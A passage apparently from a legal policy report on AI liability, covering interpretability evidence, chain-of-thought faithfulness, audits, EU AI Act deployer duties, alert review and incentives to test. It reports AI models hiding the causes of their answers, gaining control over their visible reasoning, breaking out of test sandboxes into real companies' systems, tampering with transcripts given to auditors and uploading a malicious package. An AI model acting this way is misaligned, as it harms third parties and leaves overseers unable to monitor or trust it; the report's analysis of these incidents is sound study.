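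The researchers published their code and ready-made tools for popular open models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which detects concepts that a model is poised to mention but leaves out of its answer. A maker that relies on the EU's state-of-the-art defence may soon have to explain why published tools like these could not have revealed the defect in its product.

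### Changing the model to test a cause

Steering means altering a model's activations while it works and watching what happens to the output. It can show whether something that another method found actually matters. The chain could use it on the fever syrup problem:

1. Take the average activations for messages about a child's dose and subtract the average for messages about an adult's. The difference is a direction that roughly represents "the patient is a child".
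2. Choose long messages that sometimes get wrong doses and run them 200 times. Suppose 40 answers are wrong.
3. Run them 200 more times, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length.

If the child direction cuts the wrong doses from 40 to 5 and the random ones leave about 40, the chain has good evidence that a weak representation of the child contributes to the fault. The chain does not have that evidence if random directions work just as well or the model starts writing nonsense.

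Steering is still imprecise, even in easy cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Their tool's description of the model's activations suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The second line then tended to end in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. This is evidence that the plan influenced the poem, but it does not support a developer's claim that it can reliably remove an unwanted behaviour by editing activations.

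### How far to trust visible reasoning

Visible reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and the question for a court is whether it describes what caused the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with hints:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
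3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Circuit tracing revealed a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, but its activations showed two parallel calculations, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit.

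Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a model's written reasoning can mislead, each with its own test. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, which hint tests can reveal. It may use the writing to compute something the words don't describe, in which case deleting or changing the words affects the answer in surprising ways. Or the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case the model does worse when the reasoning is paraphrased. No single test catches all three, and none of the three leading American developers publishes results for a full set of these tests.

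Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Davies and Bearman cite, studied 18 frontier models and found that models' explanations help to predict their behaviour. Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

In the pharmacy case, an explicit mistake in the raw reasoning would be useful evidence. If the reasoning contains the line "the patient is the father, aged 41", an expert can change it to "the patient is the son, aged four" and have the model finish the answer many times. If the doses become correct, the line mattered, and if they stay wrong, the family needs another explanation. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence, since the model may have used a fact without writing it down. Nobody can do this experiment with only a summary, which may also have left out the crucial line.

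This kind of evidence is getting weaker as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning.

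In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can do without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. They also found that later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described weak control as reassuring. By September, Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than its predecessors. Google DeepMind found no such increase in Gemini 4 Argon compared with an earlier Gemini model.

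The first of these causes is hard to avoid, because predicting text well is a large part of what makes a model useful. Developers could still try to repair the reasoning afterwards. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models where other training had made it harder, and to some extent in ordinary models. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

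A developer can also misread its own model's reasoning. In July 2026, Anthropic said, based on what its models had written, that they appeared to have attacked real companies' systems during tests because they believed the systems were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that its own earlier claim had been too strong. For one model, evidence from the activations only "weakly suggests" that its statements did not match its internal state. The investigators trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than their internal tools, mainly because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence. A court should be wary of any witness who is certain what a model "believed", since the developer was unsure even with complete access.

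### The price of a model that a deployer can inspect

A deployer that wants more than text can choose an open-weight model, which will usually be less capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the difference in time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The best closed model scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. (Developers may have reached these scores sooner with private models, but a deployer could not have bought those.)

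A three-month delay is hard to call unreasonable in itself. If the chain launched its assistant on the best closed model in early September, it can't easily argue in December that a model with the same score is too weak to answer questions about fever syrup.

The practical delay can be longer. A bank that won't use a Chinese model has to accept a delay of about six months. Any deployer that spends three months inspecting a model before launch adds those three months to its delay. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, but in cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The chain should therefore compare the models on its own test cases.

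If the open model makes more mistakes, choosing it so that it can be inspected exposes patients to more errors. Suppose customers ask 50,000 questions a year about doses. A closed model that gets one in 10,000 wrong would produce five wrong doses, and an open model with twice that error rate would produce ten. Inspection would have to prevent half of the open model's errors for it to do as well as the closed one.

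Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader, so fees are not the main obstacle. Running a model in-house is more expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding them would require at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. At $3 an hour per chip, renting all 16 would cost about $35,000 a month, or about $4,800 for a hundred hours of inspection.

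The chain would also need people with the right skills. An engineer who has trained classifiers could probably build a probe in a week or two, with a pharmacist to label the messages. Circuit tracing takes a specialist. Training a tool that describes activations means training two large models, so most deployers could only use a ready-made tool. That tool may no longer work well once the deployer has fine-tuned the model it is meant to describe.

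It would be reasonable to expect a large deployer to consider an open-weight model when a wrong answer could injure someone or lead to a refused loan. The most dependable benefit is being able to rerun a disputed case years later. Requiring the deployer to accept a noticeably worse model just to read its activations would be harder to justify, because present methods are much better at confirming a suspected fault than at showing its absence. For the electrician's loan, a simple scorecard gives more reliable reasons than any of these methods. A single pharmacy should not have to inspect a model.

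### Outside auditors with privileged access

An auditor could inspect a closed model on its customers' behalf, so they wouldn't have to accept a weaker one. Some developers have begun to allow this, within limits. Davies and Bearman report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had access to several developers' internal models and their raw reasoning. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw reasoning when a particular assurance requires it. Anthropic would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

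Reviewers with privileged access often get documents and transcripts rather than activations. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the main model involved. The agents had also tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Henry accepts that limited access was only part of the problem, since the tools for examining a model's internals over such a long episode are still at an early stage.

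Anthropic agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and may speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are a better model for a serious audit than a visit of a few days.

Audits can find some faults. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release methods could catch a model that it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. But an auditor who has never seen a pharmacy's instructions is unlikely to look for a rare dosing error. Several pharmacy chains could share the cost of an audit and supply their own cases. If 40 chains split a $400,000 fee, each would pay $10,000, less than the cost of running Ergo for a month. The auditor could run the cases on the closed model, apply probes and steering, and report the results without releasing the parameters.

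The chains would need the report to identify the model version, the auditor's level of access and anything the developer refused to provide or removed before publication. They should also ask whether the auditor chose its own tests. Each chain could negotiate a contract term requiring the developer to archive, for a fixed number of years, every version that served its customers, and to let an independent expert rerun a disputed conversation with access to the model's activations. The father's family could then learn something from the version that answered him, even after the developer has withdrawn it.

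## Watching a system in use and acting on warning signs

An auditor examines the version of a model that exists at the time of the audit, but the pharmacy chain's assistant keeps answering questions afterward. The chain has to monitor the assistant in use to learn how it behaves then, and what the chain finds can change its legal position within hours.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant gives an adult dose for a child, and the mother notices the mistake and ignores the answer. The chain's software logs the conversation. If nobody reads it, any dispute after a later accident will be about constructive knowledge, meaning how many logs a reasonable chain would have read and how soon. But suppose that on Wednesday the pharmacist in charge of the assistant reads the conversation and notices the mistake. From then on, a court would probably treat her knowledge that the assistant can make this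 mistake as the chain's own. If the chain leaves the assistant running unchanged and the father asks about fever syrup on Friday, the family can argue that the chain was reckless.

If the chain reads the logs, it loses its best excuse, which is that it did not know about the problem, but it could also have prevented Friday's accident by reading them. If it had acted on Wednesday afternoon to stop the assistant from answering dose questions, it would have a good defense against a later negligence claim.

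### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The lightest duty in the EU AI Act, AI literacy, applies to every deployer, including the pharmacy chain. It originally required firms to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the people who operate AI for them (European Commission, *Article 4*). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, softened this on July 27, 2026. Firms must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in anyone. Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome. A chain that gives its staff a sensible course therefore complies even if one pharmacist learns nothing from it.

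Negligence law may partly restore the old standard. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and recommends that firms keep records of their training.

High-risk systems carry heavier duties. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and override or stop it. They don't have to understand its internal computation. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties:

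- It must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system on the basis of the developer's instructions for use.
- If it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
- If it has "identified" a serious incident, it must report it immediately, first to the developer.
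- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The two triggers resemble different kinds of legal knowledge. "Reason to consider" is close to constructive knowledge, so a deployer may have to suspend a system over warning signs that nobody there understood. "Identified" sounds more like actual knowledge. A deployer that never looks might never identify an incident, but it would then be in breach of the duty to monitor. That duty depends on the developer's instructions, and if these include little about what to watch for, the deployer can comply without learning much.

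None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI covered by existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A system on the market before the 2027 date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

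If the bank graded the electrician's application in Europe, it would have to prepare for the duties that apply from 2027. Financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them. But a bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit assessor probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to meet the Article 14 duties too. The pharmacy's assistant is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

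### Vigilance that people cannot sustain

These rules assume that a person watching a machine will notice when it fails. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this assumption is false. In a 2016 experiment, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot that had already malfunctioned, even though a safe route was clearly marked. Psychologists call this excessive trust in machines "automation bias". People also get worse at spotting anomalies the longer they watch passively. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, the pilots failed to check their engine instruments for several minutes while the autothrottle was malfunctioning.

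A duty of vigilance can also put the blame on the wrong person. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls people in this position "liability sponges". A loan officer who has to approve the model's grades all day could become one too.

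The Act requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, but they point out that much of what causes the bias is beyond the developer's control. The developer designs the screen, but the deployer determines how many cases an officer handles, how tired she gets and whether anyone holds her responsible for the results. They think a deployer's duty to provide competent overseers plausibly includes making them aware of the bias.

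But awareness alone won't keep anyone alert at the end of a shift. The objection is a good reason not to treat a person's presence as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to drop human oversight, because a deployer can arrange the work so that people do it better. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. The bank could similarly have its loan officers record their own grade before seeing the model's, and discuss cases where the two differ widely. It could also add applications with known errors to the queue and count how many the officers catch. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons.

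Such records would also help a court. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because showing a bias usually takes many data points. They suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. If an officer approved 60 grades in an hour and each file was 40 pages long, the bank could hardly claim that she had reviewed the files.

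Some checks are impossible for humans. Htin's example is a tool that finds tumours from patterns no doctor can see. Asking the doctor to confirm each finding by eye adds little, and the hospital would learn more by following up patients and comparing their outcomes with the tool's predictions.

### Sixteen true alerts among five thousand

The chain's pharmacists can't read every conversation, so suppose the chain adds a monitor, a program that raises an alert when an answer looks dangerous. In a million interactions, 20 are seriously harmful. The monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

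- true alerts: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- false alerts: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- harmful answers missed: 4

The monitor correctly clears 99.5% of harmless conversations, but only about one alert in 314 is real. A pharmacist who dismissed every alert without reading it would be correct 99.7% of the time. The danger is almost the reverse of automation bias, because people learn to distrust an alarm that is nearly always false. If pharmacists wrongly dismiss a quarter of the true alerts, they and the monitor together catch only 12 of the 20 harmful answers.

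How much review is reasonable depends first on how long the system takes to handle a million interactions. At two minutes each, reading all 5,016 alerts takes about 167 hours. If the million is a year's traffic, reviewers would have about 14 alerts a day to read, which takes less than half an hour, and the chain would have little excuse for leaving any unread. If it is one day's traffic, the chain would need 28 people reviewing for six hours each. The table compares the options, assuming that reviewers recognise every true alert they read.

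| Response | Review time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 167 hours | Finds all 16 |
| Read a random tenth | 17 hours | Finds one or two, with almost a one-in-five chance of finding none |
| Read the 500 that look most severe | 17 hours | Finds 14, if the ranking puts 14 of the 16 in that group |
| Hold every flagged answer automatically | None before the answer is stopped | Stops all 16 and delays about 5,000 harmless answers |

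Random sampling is useful for measuring common problems, such as how often the alerts are false, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. It is even worse at finding what the monitor misses, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 995,000 conversations without an alert would have only a 0.4% chance of including any of the four missed cases. The chain should instead test the monitor on 100 answers that pharmacists already know to be dangerous. If it flags 80 of them, its true catch rate for answers of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%.

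Ranking by severity is much more efficient if the ranking works. In 2026, Anthropic used a similar approach to search about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

But even a perfect ranking is too slow for fever syrup, because the father may give the dose within minutes. A pharmacist who reads the alert the next morning can only help other children. When harm is quick and hard to undo, a reasonable chain would start with automatic limits, which could hold any flagged answer about a dose and refer the customer to a pharmacist. This would inconvenience about one customer in 200, which seems acceptable, though some of them might guess the dose instead of waiting. Reviewers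 could then read the most severe alerts to find out what is going wrong. For alerts about opening hours or delivery charges, checking an occasional sample is enough.

The chain should also decide in advance what would make it switch off dose answers altogether, such as two confirmed wrong doses in a week. Otherwise the decision will fall to people under pressure to keep the service running.

### Knight Capital and Two Sigma

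Two American firms faced serious consequences after failing to act on warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the broker Knight Capital installed new trading software in late July 2012. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the order router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

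After the opening, old code on the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million as a result. Senior staff could see large positions building up on a risk screen, but the screen raised no alarm, did not display the firm's limits and could not stop the orders. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that would enforce it.

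Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU's case record, *Defendant Name: Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The charges concerned inadequate controls under the market access rule, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight knew of the fault. But the SEC described the emails as an opportunity to find and fix the problem. An unread message can therefore count against a firm even if nobody intended it as a warning.

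The SEC found in January 2025 that employees of Two Sigma, an investment adviser, had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models in or before March 2019, but that the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge under the whistleblower protection rule, and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes an SEC official saying that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Two Sigma replied that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients.

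Two Sigma's employees had already found the problem, so better monitoring would have done little. The firm needed someone with the authority and a deadline to fix it. Because it delayed for more than four years, the case does not settle how quickly a firm must act. That should depend on how quickly the harm can grow. A monthly meeting could have dealt with Two Sigma's models in time, whereas Knight had less than an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market. Once trading began, only an automatic stop was likely to be fast enough.

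### When another firm's failure counts as a warning

A firm can also receive warnings from outside. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days later and, by the following day, had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The incidents happened during hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

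On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by a testing partner had given the model internet access. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

If another developer's model does the same thing in December, through another connection that should have been closed, that developer would struggle to call the accident unforeseeable. Under *Borel*, the asbestos case, a maker is expected to keep up with discoveries in its field, and these disclosures were public, prominent and about the same kind of test. Meta itself compared its case to those other companies had reported, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

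The date on which the whole industry was on notice is harder to fix. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, so a developer could argue that the July 21 disclosure did not put it on notice of ordinary misconfigurations. But Anthropic treated the disclosure as a reason to check, and found its first incidents in three days. After July 30 the specific fault was public too. A fair rule might give a developer a week or two from that date to check its test environments, or to pause the tests if it needs longer. Meta's and Google's cases would depend on when the tests took place, not when the companies announced the results. A test in June would be much easier to defend than one in late August.

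A developer can search reasonably and still miss something. In its July review, Anthropic overlooked a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found it only in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. A court should therefore judge a developer by how well it searched rather than by whether it found everything.

Later disclosures can also extend what firms have to fix. In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, and a developer that read only that account might have just closed the open connections. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless. Newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated repetitions of one incident, down from about 80% for the model originally involved. Other developers then had reason to test their models' behaviour as well as their network settings.

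The AI Act may not apply to some of these tests. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). That exemption does not fit models that their developers sell, though a separate exemption for testing before release might cover some of them.

A pharmacy chain whose assistant can only answer questions can learn little from these incidents, but they are relevant to a bank whose agents can send emails and open web pages. Telling an agent it has no internet access doesn't cut off that access, so somebody at the bank should check. Htin goes further and proposes a central database of AI failures. A failure that appeared there often enough would become a known risk, and ignorance of the database would be no defence. This would suit developers and large banks, but a single pharmacy could not read thousands of reports. It would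 be fairer to expect the pharmacy to know only about its own supplier's notices and well-publicised failures of similar systems.

### Warnings that nobody read

The case is harder if the chain's own monitor flagged the Monday conversation but the alert was still unread when the father asked his question on Friday. The chain's records would then contain the warning, but no person at the chain would know of it.

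Under the ordinary rules, that is not actual knowledge. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world*, an account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, explains that an AI system has no legal personality in English law. Courts therefore have to attribute liability to a person or company. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. English courts consider whose knowledge the particular rule was meant to cover. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), a company therefore counted as knowing about shares its investment managers had bought, although its board did not know about them.

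*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, because large companies divide information among many people. In 2010, another federal appeals court rejected this method in a case about false claims to the government. Even where the method is allowed, it only combines things that employees actually knew, so an unread alert would not count as part of the company's knowledge.

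Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using a system's own records as evidence of constructive knowledge. They argue that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks recorded in its system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its clinical data predicted it. They cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a court faulted tugboat owners for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm. A developer that ignores a warning it already has is arguably more at fault than the tugboat owners. The argument applies equally to a deployer that holds the logs.

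They also want to count knowledge "embedded" in a model's training data, which goes too far. A frontier model has probably learned from thousands of medical texts, including some about dosing errors in children. If the law treated the firm as knowing everything in them, almost every medical risk would be foreseeable, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. The texts also don't show that this assistant mixes up two patients in a long message.

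The argument about logged warnings is stronger, but false alarms complicate it. If 313 out of 314 alerts are wrong, a single alert is very weak evidence about any one conversation. If the Monday alert was the only one of its kind, a reasonable chain with heavy traffic might not have reached it by Friday. But if the queue held a dozen alerts about children's doses, all from long messages that began with an adult's medicines, the pattern was much better evidence than any single alert. A weekly count of alerts by subject would have revealed it in minutes, so in that case the chain should have known of the fault. If a manager had suspected the pattern and told staff not to review that part of the queue, a court could find wilful blindness.

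In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Beforehand, it had written an explicit warning in its visible reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed the transcripts in July, so its actual knowledge began then. Whether it should have known sooner depends on whether a reasonable developer would have watched such a test live. Anthropic probably had time to step in, because the runs in these incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. It has since acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and a developer that runs the same kind of test unwatched today will find it hard to argue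 otherwise.

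## How the wording of a duty changes what firms test and buy

Once the pharmacy chain reads its logs, it can no longer claim that it did not know about a fault. A firm can anticipate this before it pays for any testing. If only known risks create liability, a firm whose test finds a fault must choose between an expensive repair and a lawsuit it will probably lose, while a competitor that never ran the test faces neither.

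### Shavell's answer and Wagner's objection

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed how liability rules affect a firm's decision to investigate the risks it creates. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he found that strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information for society. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes saves money whenever the harm a test prevents would cost more than the test and the repair. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether a court considers only the firm's precautions or also its decision not to investigate.

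Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objected that Shavell assumed victims could find the evidence elsewhere and win their cases. Someone with cancer has to prove that a particular chemical can cause it, and often only the manufacturer is well placed to do the research. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, while one that did some might produce evidence against itself. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Regulation did not fill the gap, because a manufacturer that had avoided investigating could truthfully report that it knew of no harmful effects. Wagner (2004) added that environmental laws often penalise firms that assess their risks by regulating them more heavily.

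Her argument applies to some AI harms better than others. She excludes harms that appear immediately, because their cause is usually easier to prove. This rules out the father's case, since he knew within hours that the assistant had given his son too much medicine. The electrician is in a worse position because she sees only one refusal, and only the bank can find out whether its model refuses people like her too often.

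Wagner also distinguishes what scientists cannot find out from what a firm could have found out at reasonable cost. As an example of the first, she quotes a calculation that it would take three million animals, and three million controls, to show that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. The statistics are much the same for a language model, but three million short questions would cost only about $96,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Writing that many different questions would be harder than paying for the answers. Even so, an AI developer can investigate rare failures that a chemical company could not.

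### One test under three rules

Suppose a firm is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of containing a defect that would cause €4 million of harm to other people. A test that always finds the defect costs €50,000, and a repair costs €500,000.

- Without the test, the expected harm is 0.1 × €4,000,000 = €400,000.
- With the test, the expected cost is €50,000 + 0.1 × €500,000 = €100,000.

Testing therefore saves €300,000 on average, but the firm may not be the one that saves it.

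If the firm is liable only for what it actually knows, it pays €100,000 if it tests and nothing if it doesn't, so it doesn't test. The doctrine of wilful blindness probably won't change this, because a 10% chance is well short of the "high probability" required under *Global-Tech*. Under strict liability, an untested system costs the firm €400,000 on average, so it tests.

Under constructive knowledge, the firm has to guess the chance, *q*, that a court would hold it liable if it hadn't tested and the harm occurred. The expected cost of not testing is then *q* × €400,000. The firm tests only if that exceeds €100,000, so *q* must be above 25%. A firm that has never heard of a court ruling against a deployer for failing to test may put *q* lower.

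The same calculation supports Wagner's objection. If victims can prove causation only one time in five, a firm that doesn't test expects to pay €80,000 under strict liability, so it won't test. Strict liability also gives a firm worth less than €1 million too little reason to test, since a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of less than €100,000.

### When the test misses some defects

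Real tests miss some defects. Suppose the €50,000 test finds 80% of them. The firm's expected bill for testing and repairs falls to €90,000 because it repairs fewer defects, but the missed defects cause €80,000 of expected harm. The total of €170,000 is still far below €400,000.

A vendor also offers a token test for €5,000 that finds 5% of defects. With this test, testing and repairs cost €7,500 on average and leave €380,000 of expected harm. The table shows the firm's own expected costs, assuming that courts hold untested firms liable half the time under constructive knowledge.

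| Rule | No test | Token test | Serious test | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | €0 | €7,500 | €90,000 | No test |
| Constructive knowledge, where any test is a defence | €200,000 | €7,500 | €90,000 | Token test |
| Constructive knowledge, where only a serious test is a defence | €200,000 | €197,500 | €90,000 | Serious test |
| Strict liability | €400,000 | €387,500 | €170,000 | Serious test |

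If courts accept any test, a duty to test can therefore fail almost as badly as no duty, because the firm buys the token test and reduces expected harm by only €20,000. To prevent this, a court has to ask how likely the test was to find the defect, which is hard for a judge comparing two long reports with similar headings. Positive controls would help because they measure how often a test catches a planted fault.

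Courts can also be too hard on firms that tested. If hindsight leads them to rule against every firm whose serious test missed the defect, testing costs the firm €170,000 under constructive knowledge as well. Testing then saves the firm money only if courts would hold an untested firm liable more than 42.5% of the time.

A fault-based rule can also cause too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this point to a related 1992 article by Kaplow and Shavell, who argued that a careful firm escapes all liability and so gains more from information than society does. If untested firms always lost in court and a serious test were a complete defence, the test would save the firm €310,000 but society as a whole only €230,000. Firms would then be willing to pay for some tests that cost more than the harm they prevent.

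### Four remedies and the case against each

A legislature could order the test, so that a firm couldn't skip it for fear of the result. But the legislature has to choose the test in advance, and firms will then improve whatever the test measures. The legislature may also order tests of systems that don't need them. If the chance of a defect were 1% instead of 10%, the original perfect test would cost €55,000 with repairs and prevent only €40,000 of harm.

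Wagner prefers to presume against firms that have not tested. Under her proposal, a claimant would show that the manufacturer had not done a minimum of testing, that she was exposed to the product in normal use, and that she has a serious illness it might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Some courts have done something similar without a formal rule. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri appeals court excused gaps in the claimants' proof because the company had not recorded its toxic emissions. (The presumptions in the EU's Product Liability Directive also help claimants with technical evidence, but do not depend on whether the firm tested.)

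Such a presumption will sometimes make a firm pay for harm it did not cause. Wagner accepts that it could bankrupt some manufacturers, and suggests a grace period of five to ten years and perhaps a cap on damages. A grace period that long would outlast most AI models now in use. A minimum testing requirement also gives a firm a reason to stop testing when the required tests produce a worrying but uncertain result, since it has met the requirement and further tests might only strengthen the case against it.

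For that reason, Wagner would also give immunity to manufacturers that carry out comprehensive tests and find their product safe. This protection, called a safe harbour, gives firms a strong reason to test, but victims of the defects that the tests miss get nothing, and firms have no reason to improve the tests. Suppose spending another €20,000 raised the share of defects found from 80% to 95%. The total cost to everyone would fall from €170,000 to €137,500, but a firm with immunity would not spend the money, because its own costs would rise from €90,000 to €117,500.

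A narrower safe harbour could protect the test results while leaving the victim's claim intact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already does this for lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination. Applicants and regulators generally cannot obtain the results if the lender takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers, but not an analysis of existing loan files. If the electrician's bank submitted invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the results would probably be protected. A legislature that made such testing compulsory would remove the protection, because the Act covers only voluntary tests.

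This seems better than full immunity because the lender has to act on what it learns. But a rejected applicant may never see the best evidence of discrimination, and has to trust the lender's account of what it corrected.

Lawyers often recommend using legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. DLA Piper's alert *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests a privileged review with outside counsel to find and fix gaps in existing bias audits. A firm that would otherwise be afraid to look for problems may agree to a confidential review.

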